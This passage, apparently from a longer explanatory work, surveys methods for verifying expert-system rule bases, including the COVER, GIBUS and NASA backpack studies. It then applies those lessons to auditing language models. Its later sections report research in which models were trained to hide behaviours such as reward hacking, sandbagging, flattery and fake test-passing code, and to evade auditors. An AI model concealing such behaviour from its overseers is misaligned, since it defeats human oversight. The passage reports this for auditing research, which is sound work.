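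KB-Reducer took ten hours to check a knowledge base of 570 rules and generated 35,000 sets of inputs. In theory it could take far longer. With 25 inputs that can each be true, false or absent, there are 3²⁵ possible sets, or about 847 billion. Ginsberg argued that this would rarely matter, because people would have to write millions of rules to make so many distinctions. Boeing's experience supported his view. It used a later version on seven of its own expert systems, and none came close to the worst case. The checks found a variety of faults, but they still required a great deal of computation.

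Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues at Lockheed meant their Expert Systems Validation Associate (EVA) to check programs written in any expert system language. To test whether a rule was redundant, EVA removed it and tried to prove its conclusion from the remaining rules. It could also try to prove that a knowledge base would never break a stated condition, which is one way to check a minimum requirement. But Preece and colleagues found only toy examples in the published work on EVA, with no results from large knowledge bases in real use. Lockheed later stopped developing EVA, partly because it was hard to move to other computers.

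Preece's group at Concordia University in Montreal developed COVER with funding from Bell Canada. It runs the checks that take little computation first, so that users can correct simple mistakes before checking chains of rules. Otherwise, one duplicated rule can produce an anomaly in every chain that uses it.

COVER also has a faster way of looking for missing rules. It tries small combinations of inputs before large ones, and if a small combination has no answer, it skips every larger combination that contains it. It combines two inputs only if the existing rules connect them. One knowledge base of 144 rules had 49 inputs with three possible values each. A full table would have needed 3⁴⁹ rows, or about 240 billion trillion, but COVER generated only about 11,000 combinations.

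This saving means that COVER may not check a combination of symptoms if the builders never realised they matter together, because no rule will connect them. It is better at finding gaps in what the builders had thought about than at finding dangers they never considered.

### What COVER found in finished systems

In *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on five expert systems. The builders had already tested all five to their own satisfaction, usually on many cases, and delivered them to users. *Building the Right System Right* (1998) summarises the results for the four from outside Concordia.

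| System | Size (rules or similar items) | Redundancy | Conflict | Circularity | Deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault diagnosis for an astronaut's jet backpack (NASA and Lockheed) | 170 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advice on choosing adhesive tape (3M) | 230 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Health care planning (UK health service) | 405 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| Fault diagnosis (Bell Canada) | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

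These figures probably do not count every anomaly. The 1998 summary lists no deficiency in the Bell Canada system, but Preece and Shinghal discuss a missing rule that COVER reported there, which turned out to be harmless. The summary may therefore omit some false alarms.

The number of anomalies did not depend simply on size. The health care planner had by far the most conflicts, although the Bell Canada system was more than twice as large. The planner's rules made heavy use of variables, which let one rule cover many cases, and Preece and Shinghal suggest that this gave its builders more opportunities for mistakes.

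In one of those conflicts, a rule in the planner concluded that a homeless patient would not be going home. Another rule marked every question about a homeless patient's home as irrelevant, including whether the patient was going home. The program could therefore give the same question two answers, "no" and "irrelevant". Each rule looks sensible on its own, so a specialist reading them one at a time could easily miss the conflict.

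An anomaly in the backpack program was more relevant to safety. One rule was supposed to detect that the automatic attitude hold, which keeps the astronaut from turning, had failed to correct a roll. The rule required the attitude hold to be off and its gyroscope to be on, which was impossible. It should have required the attitude hold to be on. COVER classed the rule as redundant because it could never apply. Removing it would not have changed the program's behavior, but the program needed the rule to detect that failure, so the right repair was to correct the condition.

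### Symptoms, not errors

The backpack rule shows why Preece and Shinghal treat anomalies as symptoms of probable errors rather than as errors in themselves. The checker finds a pattern, and a person has to decide whether anything is wrong and what to do about it. Deleting every redundant rule would have removed the faulty diagnosis of the attitude hold along with the harmless duplicates.

Other anomalies needed no repair. The Bell Canada system had a rule for a particular set of four warning lamps and a more general rule for three of them. COVER reported an overlap, but the system always tried the more specific rule first, so it gave the right advice. The builders considered making the general rule more precise but decided this would complicate it too much. A later programmer could still cause a failure by reordering the rules.

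The harmless missing rule in the same system would have covered the case where someone replaces a fuse that has not blown. Nobody needs advice for that, but COVER had no information about how people repair telephone equipment.

Preece and Shinghal found three types of anomaly that were often harmless: overlaps resolved by the order of the rules, loops the builders intended, and gaps where the program was supposed to do nothing. The checks that took the least effort were the most useful, because they found many anomalies and most of those pointed to real errors. A developer with little time could therefore get much of the benefit from a quick check for misspellings and impossible conditions.

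In every one of these systems, COVER found real faults that earlier testing had missed. But nobody knew how many faults the systems contained, so the study cannot show what share COVER missed. Measuring that share requires planting known faults in a system and counting how many COVER fails to find.

### A consistent rule can still be wrong

All these tools compare rules only with each other and with any forbidden combinations people have supplied, so they can miss a rule that is medically wrong. Suppose someone had typed 2,500 instead of 250 in rule 80 of the cytoxan example. A patient could receive ten times the intended dose, but the checker would report exactly the same problems as before, because no other normal rule applies in row 1 and there would be no conflict to detect.

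Suwa and colleagues' own examples contain oddities that their checker did not flag. In row 3 of the cytoxan table, the default rule adds 50 to the previous dose, although a patient in the first cycle may not have had one. The checker reported no problems in a table for the drug DTIC, which gives 25 percent of the usual dose to patients with a white cell count between 1.5 and 2 thousand, 50 percent to those in a somewhat higher range, and 100 percent by default. No rule covers counts below 1.5 thousand, so going by the table alone, the patients with the fewest white cells would receive the full dose.

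ONCOCIN probably postponed treatment for such patients through other rules, and nothing in the paper suggests that anyone received a dangerous dose. But the checker looked at one group of rules at a time and had no information that a low white cell count makes chemotherapy more dangerous. The default that prevented a false report of a missing rule could also have hidden a rule that really was missing.

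A specialist can supply some of the missing knowledge. If an oncologist says that a very low white cell count and a full dose must never occur together, a tool like KB-Reducer can search for any set of inputs that leads to both. It covers all the inputs that the rules can distinguish, which no set of test patients could do. This works well for a minimum requirement that someone can state exactly, but it doesn't help find a danger that nobody has written down or determine whether a permitted dose is the best one.

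Answering that question takes cases and medical judgement. ONCOCIN had this kind of test as well as a check of its rules. In 1985, Hickam and colleagues compared its advice with physicians' treatment decisions.

### Contradictions in specifications for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no knowledge base to check in this way. But some developers write long documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents state principles in ordinary language, and the principles can conflict or leave gaps, as rules can.

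Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such problems. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to choose between two reasonable values, and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' answers differed significantly in more than 70,000 cases. Strong disagreement often pointed to a problem in a specification, such as contradictory principles or an ambiguous passage.

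For example, a user might ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. A principle of assuming good intentions supports a full answer, while a principle of preventing harm may support a guarded one. If the specification gives neither principle priority, this resembles row 6 of the cytoxan table, where two normal rules gave different doses. The specification's writers can resolve the conflict as ONCOCIN's builders did, by making one principle a default that applies only when nothing more important does. The Model Spec already does some of this, since it ranks instructions by authority and lets users override some of its defaults.

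The search for contradictions is much less complete than it was for ONCOCIN, though. Nobody can list every situation in which two principles might clash, so even 300,000 requests are only a sample. The method also finds contradictions indirectly, from differences in the models' answers. Models from different companies may answer differently because their developers trained them differently, even where a specification is clear. They may also give the same bad answer, which the method would miss. Disagreement is therefore a symptom in Preece and Shinghal's sense, and a person still has to read the specification to find out whether it is at fault.

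Correcting a specification also does less than correcting a rule. ONCOCIN's inference engine applied the rules exactly as written, so repairing rule 600 would have changed the dose for every patient in row 6. Developers use a specification to guide training, but the trained model may not follow it. They can check whether the specification is coherent by reading it, but they have to test the model to find out whether it behaves as specified.

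### Reading the network itself

Interpretability researchers try to inspect a model more directly by working out what the parts of its network do. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a method called dictionary learning, which breaks down the activity of neurons, the small units that make up a network, into patterns called features. They split a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model into more than 4,000 features, many of which responded to one recognisable thing, such as DNA sequences or legal language. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found millions of features in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, including some related to deception and to security flaws in code. They warned that these were only a small part of what the model had learned, and that finding the rest with the same method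 would be too expensive.

A list of features makes inspecting a network a little more like proofreading a knowledge base, since a specialist can look through the list for anything suspicious. Checking the network as Suwa and colleagues checked ONCOCIN would take much more information. Their checker had the exact conditions and result of every rule, but a feature's label only summarises when the feature tends to be active, and its effect on the answer depends on many other features.

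It is also unclear what would count as a conflict in a network. Two ONCOCIN rules that gave different doses in the same situation were a mistake, because only one dose could be right. But a network weighs evidence partly by having some features push towards an answer while others push against it. Preece and colleagues met a simpler version of this problem in expert systems with numerical weights, and they excluded those systems from their definitions of the four anomalies.

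## How many planted faults testing found in a satellite battery adviser

A tester who plants known faults in a working program can calculate a method's detection rate, which Preece and Shinghal's study of COVER could not provide. If a method finds 15 of 20 planted faults, its detection rate is 75 percent, at least for faults like those.

Preece, Talbot and Vignollet planted 77 faults in GIBUS, an expert system that advised on satellite batteries, and looked for them with three tools (*Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, 1997). Together the tools found 55 of the faults (71 percent), but only one of the ten that were wrong numbers.

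### A program to protect batteries

A satellite in low orbit runs on batteries for 35 to 40 minutes at a time while it passes through the Earth's shadow. Draining the batteries too far shortens their life. In extreme cases, some cells reverse their polarity and produce hydrogen, which can destroy the satellite. The company Electronique Serge Dassault built GIBUS for the European Space Agency to help operators prevent this. On every orbit, GIBUS took readings from the batteries, looked for problems such as short circuits and overheating, and advised the operator on how to stop them from recurring.

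GIBUS had 207 rules. Of these, 82 screened the readings for errors and unusual values, 64 diagnosed problems and 19 gave advice. The other 42 calculated quantities that no instrument measured and the range in which each reading should fall, using a mathematical model from the battery manufacturer SAFT.

### Three faulty copies and three tools

GIBUS had already been validated, so Preece and colleagues treated their version as free of faults. They made three copies and planted 26, 26 and 25 faults in them. Different people experienced in debugging expert systems chose each set of faults, taking care to ignore what the tools could and could not detect. They chose from eight types of mistake that Preece and Shinghal had found in real systems.

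The consistency checker, SACCO, detected anomalies such as duplicate rules, loops, impossible conditions and values of the wrong type. It could also search for chains of rules that ended in a contradiction, but only if it was told which facts could never be true together. Two long interviews with the space agency's experts had produced little of this information. The interviews took place well after the company had built GIBUS, and the experts had trouble remembering the details. Preece and colleagues therefore did not use this function.

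The completeness checker sorted the program's attributes, the quantities and states its rules refer to, into inputs, outputs and intermediate results. An input should appear only in the "if" parts of rules, an output only in the "then" parts, and an intermediate result in both. If an intermediate result no longer appears in any "then" part, no rule can set it, and someone has probably deleted or damaged the rule that did.

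The third tool, SYCOJET, generated test cases. It worked backwards from each possible conclusion to the inputs that could lead to it, then chose random values that met the conditions along the way. Preece and colleagues used it to make three test sets:

- 14 cases, meant to exercise 10 percent of the rules
- 29 cases, meant to exercise 37.5 percent
- 38 cases, meant to exercise 46 percent

The researchers ran each tool on each faulty version without correcting any faults between runs. A tool's output gave them only a symptom, such as a wrong diagnosis or an attribute that no rule gave a value to. They had to trace the symptom to a fault and propose a correction, using the program's documentation but not the clean copy.

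### What each tool found

The table below adds up the results for the three versions. A fault that several tools found appears in each of their columns.

| Type of fault | Planted | Found by any tool | Consistency checker | Completeness checker | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object (for example, the wrong class of equipment) | 13 | 13 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Wrong value for an attribute | 14 | 13 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
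| Wrong attribute | 12 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Missing rule | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Missing, extra or wrong condition in a rule | 13 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Typing or pasting mistake | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Missing or wrong conclusion in a rule | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong number | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 77 | 55 | 30 | 26 | 25 |

No tool found more than 39 percent of the faults, but the tools tended to find different ones. Two or more tools found 31 to 32 percent of the planted faults in each version, or 24 in all. Only one tool found each of the other 31 detected faults: the completeness checker found 13, the test cases ten and the consistency checker eight. (A later review by Preece gives a smaller overlap, which does not match the tables in the 1997 paper.) Missing rules are the clearest example of how the tools complemented each other. Only the completeness checker found any, because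 a deleted rule leaves a consistency checker nothing to compare, and a test case can reveal the gap only if it covers the situation that the rule handled.

The tools together found 62 percent of the faults in one version, 68 percent in another and 85 percent in the third. The program and the tools were the same each time, so the difference came from the faults. Testing with only one set of faults could have given a figure more than 20 points too high or too low for another set.

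The tools also required very different amounts of human work. Following up the consistency checker's reports took about two hours per version, compared with four hours for the completeness checker and two days for the test cases. The consistency checker was the easiest to use because it identified the rule, and the part of it, that looked wrong. A failed test case shows only that the answer is wrong, and the cause may lie many rules back. Per hour of human work, the consistency checker found roughly ten times as many faults as the test cases. These figures leave out the time of battery experts, who in an ordinary project would have to supply the knowledge for both checkers and the right answer to each test case.

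### Why the wrong numbers escaped

Suppose a rule should warn the operator when a reading falls below 3, but someone has typed 4. The rule still refers to the right attribute, has a value of the right type and connects to the same rules, so neither checker reports an error. Like the mistyped dose in the ONCOCIN example, the mistake shows up only when someone runs the program.

Even then, it takes the right input. The correct and faulty rules give the same answer for every reading except those between 3 and 4. If readings are spread evenly from 0 to 100, only one random test case in a hundred will fall in that gap. Even if all 38 cases in the largest test set reached the rule, the chance that at least one would expose the mistake would be

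1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.32

or about 32 percent. Most cases never reached a given rule at all, because each set exercised less than half of the rules.

Testers can do better by choosing inputs at and just beside the limits in each rule, instead of at random. A reading of 3.9 would expose this mistake, as long as someone knew that the program should not give a warning. SYCOJET did not choose inputs this way in the experiment, although another researcher had already proposed adding the method.

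Ten faults are too few to measure a detection rate precisely. A true rate of up to about 45 percent could plausibly have produced one detection in ten. But the tools found 81 percent of the other faults, so wrong numbers were clearly harder to find. They may also have been among the most dangerous faults, because the limits in the rules determined when an operator learned that a battery was draining too far. Preece and colleagues counted every fault equally and did not estimate how much harm each could do.

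The tools also missed every duplicated or slightly altered condition. Plausible mistakes are generally hard to catch, even for newer checkers. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes a test in which the experimenter planted 450 errors in documents and had Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro look for them. Among the 180 errors that were scored, the model was worst at finding the most plausible ones, and it also reported errors that did not exist. The test used one model with one scored run per condition, so its exact detection rates mean little, but the pattern matches that of GIBUS.

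### Exercising the rules and covering the situations

In their introduction to a *special issue on verification and validation*, Plant and Preece (1996) wrote that testing an expert system with cases has two main difficulties, covering enough of the system and deciding whether its answers are acceptable. The GIBUS experiment provides evidence on both.

In two of the three faulty versions, test sets with higher rule coverage found more faults. In the third, the 38 cases found fewer faults than the 29, which Preece and colleagues could not explain. The larger set cannot have included all of the smaller one, or it would have found at least the same faults. Higher coverage therefore generally helped, but the inputs each rule received also mattered.

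*Applications of Rule-Base Coverage Measures to Expert System Evaluation* (Barr, 1997) distinguishes a test set's coverage of the rules from its completeness, which is how well it represents the situations the system will meet in use. A test set can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose one test case makes a battery adviser's overheating rule apply, and another makes its short-circuit rule apply. Both rules count as covered, but nobody has tested a battery that overheats because of a short circuit. The two rules may give conflicting advice in that situation.

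To deal with this, Barr proposed five measures of coverage. The weakest requires at least one test case for each final conclusion. Stronger ones require cases that connect each intermediate result, or each individual finding, to every final conclusion it can support. The strongest requires the test set to use every link between rules at least once. Even such a test set may not run every combination of rules. Barr considered running them all impractical for most systems.

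If no test exercises a rule, either the test set covers too little or the rule is unnecessary and the developer can remove it. Barr leaves this decision to the developer and the expert. It needs particular care in a safety system, because a rule for a rare emergency would look unnecessary if the test set contained only ordinary cases.

The structure of the rules also shows which tests to repeat after a change. In a small prototype of AI/RHEUM, an expert system for diagnosing joint and connective tissue diseases, 57 percent of the intermediate results that could lead to a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis could also lead to a diagnosis of mixed connective tissue disease. A developer who changes the rheumatoid arthritis rules should therefore rerun the test cases for both diseases.

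A tester can cover the situations by dividing them into categories and taking some cases from each, which sounds easier than covering the rules. But Zualkernan and Lin (1993) calculated in *An Analysis of Output-Based Partition Testing for Heuristic Classification Expert Systems* that this does surprisingly little to expose failures. One of their examples was the MYCIN study, whose cases had to include four types of meningitis. In their simulations, a tester who picked one case from each of four categories was only 2 to 7 percent more likely to see at least one failure than a tester who picked four cases at random.

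Taking more cases from the categories with the most failures worked better, exposing up to 47 percent more failures than random choice. But a tester would have to know in advance which categories those were. Zualkernan and Lin also had to assume how failures were spread across the categories, since nobody had measured this in real expert systems. Their result is a reason to doubt the belief of MYCIN's builders that ten varied cases tested much more of the system than ten ordinary ones would have.

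### The advantage of a clean copy

Plant and Preece's other difficulty, judging the answers, hardly arose with GIBUS because Preece and colleagues got the right answer to every test case by running it on the clean copy. If the consistency checker reported the same anomaly in the clean copy and a faulty version, they dismissed it as harmless. They also used the clean copy to specify for the completeness checker which attributes should be inputs and outputs.

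Developers of a new expert system have no such copy to supply the right answers, so they usually have to ask specialists. Tsai, Vishnuvajjala and Zhang (1997), in *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, point out that specialists are expensive and often disagree. Another group that wanted to generate tests for ONCOCIN had to build a separate model of the system to get the expected answers.

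The clean copy probably made some faults easier to find, because a computer comparison shows any difference between two numbers, while a battery expert might accept a slightly wrong value. Preece and colleagues recognized this problem. They also saw that the comparison could reveal a deleted rule simply because it ran in one version and not the other, so they ignored such differences unless something else pointed to the fault. Their documentation helped too, since it included a listing of GIBUS in its original programming language, with the correct rules.

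In other ways they were at a disadvantage. A battery expert could have suggested more realistic test cases and would have traced wrong answers to their causes more easily. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

The clean copy also let Preece and colleagues discard COVER's reports of harmless anomalies without studying them, which a developer could not do. Their experiment therefore measures how many faults the tools can find, but not how many false alarms a developer would have to examine to find them.

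### A small system where manual testing won

Checkers had looked much weaker in an earlier experiment at the University of Minnesota. *Comparative evaluation of expert system testing methods*, by Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai, compared several test methods on MAPS, a 41-rule expert system that diagnosed problems in computer chip manufacturing. According to Tsai and colleagues, MAPS used the methods of an expert with 12 years' experience and performed better than another expert with seven.

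The Minnesota team planted faults one at a time, so one fault could not hide another or be mistaken for it, as could happen in GIBUS. They also planted faults at different stages of development. A fault in the specification was a mistake about what the program should do, and it carried through into the design and the rules. The table below shows Preece's summary of the results.

| Method | Specification faults found | Design faults found | Programming faults found |
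|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 38% | 27% | 19% |
| Test cases meant to exercise the rules | 54% | 68% | 74% |
| Test cases drawn from what the system should do | 75% | 92% | 62% |

Testing by hand found more faults than the rule checker at every stage. Test cases drawn from the system's intended behaviour found the most specification and design faults, while cases built around the rules found the most programming faults. One likely reason is that an early mistake can produce many faults in the finished program, as Tsai and colleagues note, so it shows up in many situations. A mistake in a single rule affects fewer situations, and testers are more likely to reach it with cases chosen for that rule.

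Zualkernan and Lin concluded from these results that ordinary testing was much more effective than checking the rules. Preece disagreed because MAPS was small enough for testers to try every possible case, which is rarely true of an expert system in industrial use. The MAPS rule checker was also very basic, since it could only compare rules in pairs. With GIBUS, the more capable consistency checker found 39 percent of the faults and the test cases found 32 percent.

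The two results are compatible. Running a program is the better way to find faults when testers can run almost all of it, because every fault that matters will eventually produce a wrong answer. In GIBUS, each test set ran only a minority of the rules, and only the checkers could examine the others. A general-purpose model is much closer to GIBUS in this respect, but its testers have no rule checker.

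The Minnesota team did not record which faults were found by more than one method, so their results cannot show whether the rule checker would have found any faults that the manual tests missed. All these experiments, including one on two nuclear power systems, covered only a handful of programs. Preece concluded in 2001 that the field knew very little about how well the methods worked.

### Planting hidden behaviours in language models

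Researchers now use the same method to test ways of auditing language models. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour, such as favouring one country's interests, and then see whether an auditor who does not know about the behaviour can find it. They call such a model a "model organism", after the animals biologists study in the laboratory.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how its training scored its answers, and trained it to conceal this. They then had four teams of people investigate the model. Three teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. In a later auditing game of this kind, auditors who could only send messages to the models and read the replies could not tell which ones were deliberately doing badly on tests. Four teams and one model are too few to give a detection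 rate, and researchers cannot repeat the game with people who already know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a larger collection and replaced the human auditors with an AI model. They used 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and writing code that passes a programming problem's tests without solving the problem. For each behaviour they trained four versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models in all. Two versions learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other two learned it from 40,000 invented documents that described a model with the behaviour.

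At first, many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues trained them further to stop this, again in two ways. One version of each pair learned from examples of good concealment. The other also learned from confessions marked as bad, which made it better at concealment.

The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model under investigation and use one additional method. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. Each combination of model and method had 16 audits.

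| Method available to the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The model continues plain text outside the chat format; a helper model writes many varied openings | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message; a helper model writes the prompts | 53.2% |
| The model continues an answer whose first words a helper model has supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
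| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best method missed the behaviour in 42 percent of audits, even though the auditor knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. These rates also don't account for false alarms, since an audit could count as a success even if nine of the guesses were wrong. A developer auditing a real model does not know whether it has a hidden behaviour, so they would also need to know how often the auditor reports a problem in a model that has none.

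As with GIBUS, different methods found different things. Auditors with Petri's summaries recognised models that agreed with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for chat alone. But they recognised models that withheld information to protect animals in only 37 of 64, compared with 60 for chat alone. Adding the summaries to chat did not combine the strengths of both. Auditors with the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri. Preece and colleagues avoided this problem by running each tool separately and adding up the results afterwards.

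Auditors also had trouble getting from a symptom to its cause. In a model that faked its solutions, one method for reading internal activity showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a strong clue, but the auditors kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Tracing symptoms also took most of the human time with GIBUS, where the investigators could at least read the rules.

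The results depended even more on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. Averaged over all methods, auditors succeeded 51.3 percent of the time with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, but only 22.2 percent of the time with models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On that harder group, no method improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Methods that read or changed the network's internal activity raised the success rate on the easiest models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger concealment training.

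### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

The detection rate for planted faults applies to real faults only if the planted faults resemble real ones. About 13 percent of the faults in GIBUS were wrong numbers. If half had been wrong numbers, and the tools had found each kind at the same rate, they would have found about 45 percent of all the faults instead of 71 percent. Preece wanted researchers to base planted faults on records of mistakes in real projects, but such records were hard to get, partly because developers did not like to publicise their failures.

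Preece and colleagues took their types of mistake from real expert systems. Researchers have far fewer real examples of hidden behaviours in language models to copy, and planting them can leave traces of its own. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained on narrow subjects. They fed unrelated web text to each model and its original version, then subtracted one's internal activity from the other's. In a model with false beliefs about baking, the difference pointed to words such as "culinary". An AI auditor with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as auditors who could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

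This may make planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces appear because all the training examples share a subject, and they could mostly remove the traces by mixing in unrelated text. A behaviour that emerged gradually during a model's broad training might leave no such trace. *AuditBench* contains a similar clue, in a model trained to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When auditors had the model write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, apparently because its training conversations had contained such users.

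Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined models from two earlier studies and found that the training had damaged many of them. Some could no longer explain their decisions, and others repeated themselves in ordinary conversation. The damage also apparently obscured evidence of the planted behaviour. In a group of 19 models with harmless quirks, one simple way of reading internal activity revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). A success rate on planted behaviours may therefore be too high or too low, depending on how the researchers trained the models and which method the auditor uses.

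Wang and colleagues want researchers to check that a model organism shows the planted behaviour, keeps the original model's abilities, and produces answers and internal activity much like the original's. If it falls short, they suggest blending it with the original. If W₀ stands for the original model's numerical weights and W₁ for the weights after planting, the blend is

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

where q is between 0 and 1. At q = 1 the model has the full behaviour and all the damage, and at q = 0 it is the original again. The researcher looks for a value in between that keeps the behaviour and restores most of the abilities. Wang and colleagues also planted more realistic behaviours, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman, which a medical model could plausibly learn from its training data.

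Minder and colleagues' method needs the original model, just as the GIBUS experiment needed a clean copy. A company that audits its own model can compare it with earlier versions, but any of them may also have the behaviour. Outsiders often have no earlier version. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes looking for significant differences between a model's answers and those of similar models from other companies. This can show that a model is unusual, but the result depends on which models the auditor chooses, and a fault that all the models share would not appear as a difference.

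Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each auditing method on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which of them future models will most resemble. For a safety decision, the results on the hardest group of models deserve the most weight. If a method finds a known behaviour in about one audit in five, a failure to find anything in a new model gives little assurance.

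## The Manned Maneuvering Unit and testing for rare, serious failures

A clean test result means more when the test was likely to catch a failure. This matters most for programs that deal with rare emergencies, because ordinary test cases may never include one. In 1990, NASA published a study of such a program, a prototype for finding and handling faults in an astronaut's jet backpack. The prototype handled most situations correctly but failed in some of the most dangerous ones.

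The Manned Maneuvering Unit was a backpack that let astronauts fly free of the Space Shuttle in 1984. It had 24 small nitrogen thrusters and two control systems, side A and side B, which normally worked together. If one side failed, the astronaut switched it off and flew on the other in backup mode. Before doing so, the astronaut had to notice the failure and work out which side was responsible, which limited how NASA could use the backpack. If the second side failed too, the Shuttle had to rescue the astronaut.

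Dennis Lawler and Linda Williams of the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas built an expert system to take over this job and reported on it in 1988. It had 104 rules, 73 of which listed the thrusters that should fire for each command. To tilt in one direction, for example, side A had to fire thrusters B1 and F3 while side B fired none. If the thrusters firing on one side did not match the list, the program treated that side as faulty. It then tested both sides in backup mode and chose one, or told the astronaut to call for help if neither worked.

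There is no sign that the program ever flew. Preece and Shinghal list it as a demonstration system that was not in use. It modelled a much simpler backpack than the real one, and it assumed that the backpack's two sides shared information about their condition, which the real sides apparently did not. Lawler and Williams nevertheless presented it as a serious attempt to use AI in what would eventually be a critical role. *Testing validation tools on CLIPS-based expert systems* describes how Lockheed tried its EVA checking tools on the program, which may be why Preece credits the program to NASA and Lockheed.

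### What Rushby and Crow found

*Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery* (1990) describes how John Rushby and Judith Crow, of the research institute SRI International, examined the program for NASA. They wrote down what the program should do, then tried to prove that it carried out its steps in the right order. They looked for suspicious patterns in the rules by using a checking tool and a text editor, and by reading the rules. They also ran thousands of test cases, most of which another program had generated, and mapped the sequences in which the rules could apply.

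| Fault | Effect | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| No proper handling of cases without a command | The program runs forever and reports nothing | Test cases |
| No check for two commands at once | The program skips its tests and reports that all is well | Test cases |
| Results depend on the order of the rules in the file | After a reordering, a faulty side can pass without a test | The failed proof, then experiments |
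| Four rules require the automatic attitude hold to be off when it should be on | The program cannot recognise certain failures to correct a roll | Reading the rules |
| A premature report that both sides are involved | A misleading message before the program has tested the second side | Test cases |
| One fuel rule omits a condition that all the similar rules have | The rule can apply when another part has already failed | Reading the rules |
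| Misspelt facts and a duplicated rule name | Some rules do not connect as intended | Checking tool and reading |

The first fault is probably the most dangerous. If a thruster fires without a command, something is clearly wrong, and the backpack may be pushing the astronaut away from the Shuttle. In this situation, the program went into an endless loop and never reported the fault.

The second fault produced a falsely reassuring report. In one test, the astronaut's controls called for a turn and a sideways or vertical movement together, and side A fired only one of the two thrusters it should have. The program reported that both sides were on, then stopped. The test inputs also included an implausible setting, with the attitude hold on and its gyroscope off. But Rushby and Crow argued that a broken machine can produce such inputs and that the program should at least have reported them.

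The third fault caused no failure in the version they received, so no amount of testing on that version would have revealed it. Once the program suspected a side, two kinds of rule became ready to run at the same time. One kind tested the side in backup mode, and the other concluded that it had passed. CLIPS, the language in which Lawler and Williams wrote the program, ran whichever came first in the file, and the tests came first. When Rushby and Crow put the other rules first, the program suspected a faulty side but declared it sound without testing it. The CLIPS manual warned users not to rely on this order, so a new version of CLIPS could have caused the same failure even if nobody changed the rules.

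Rushby and Crow also objected to the recovery plan itself. When side A failed, the program tested side A's backup mode first and then side B's. But a side that has failed in normal mode has probably failed in backup mode too, so the test could make the thrusters fire wrongly while an astronaut was wearing the unit. They proposed switching to side B at once and trying side A only if side B failed too. The program followed the plan correctly, so comparing the program with the plan could not have exposed the danger.

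### Why this says little about the methods

These were real faults that nobody had planted, so, as with COVER, the study cannot show what share of the program's faults went unnoticed. Preece found the study interesting but did not consider it reliable evidence about the methods.

The study cannot rank the methods either, because the same two people used all of them on the same program, and what they learned from one helped them with the next. They found the problem with rule order because their attempted proof did not match what the program did when they ran it. Rewriting the program in BASIC, which took about 100 lines compared with 1,467 for the CLIPS rules, helped them understand how the program mishandled several commands at once. If they had started with test cases, the last column of the table might be quite different.

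The program was also an easy test case. Lawler and Williams had built it as a demonstration and had not tested it exhaustively, which was one reason Rushby and Crow wanted to study it. It followed a fixed procedure instead of searching for an answer, so Rushby and Crow concluded that it was not really AI software. The COVER checker later reported one of the faulty attitude-hold rules too, so more than one method could find that fault, but this does not show whether both examinations missed other faults.

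More broadly, Rushby and Crow doubted that any known technique could assure the reliability of a program written in a language such as CLIPS and large enough to protect a real backpack. One unsuitable prototype is too little evidence for that conclusion, as they partly acknowledged, but others at NASA were also cautious. Johnson wrote in *Validation of Highly Reliable, Real-Time Knowledge-Based Systems* that NASA needed a credible way to validate expert systems before using them where lives or missions depended on them.

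### How badly can it fail?

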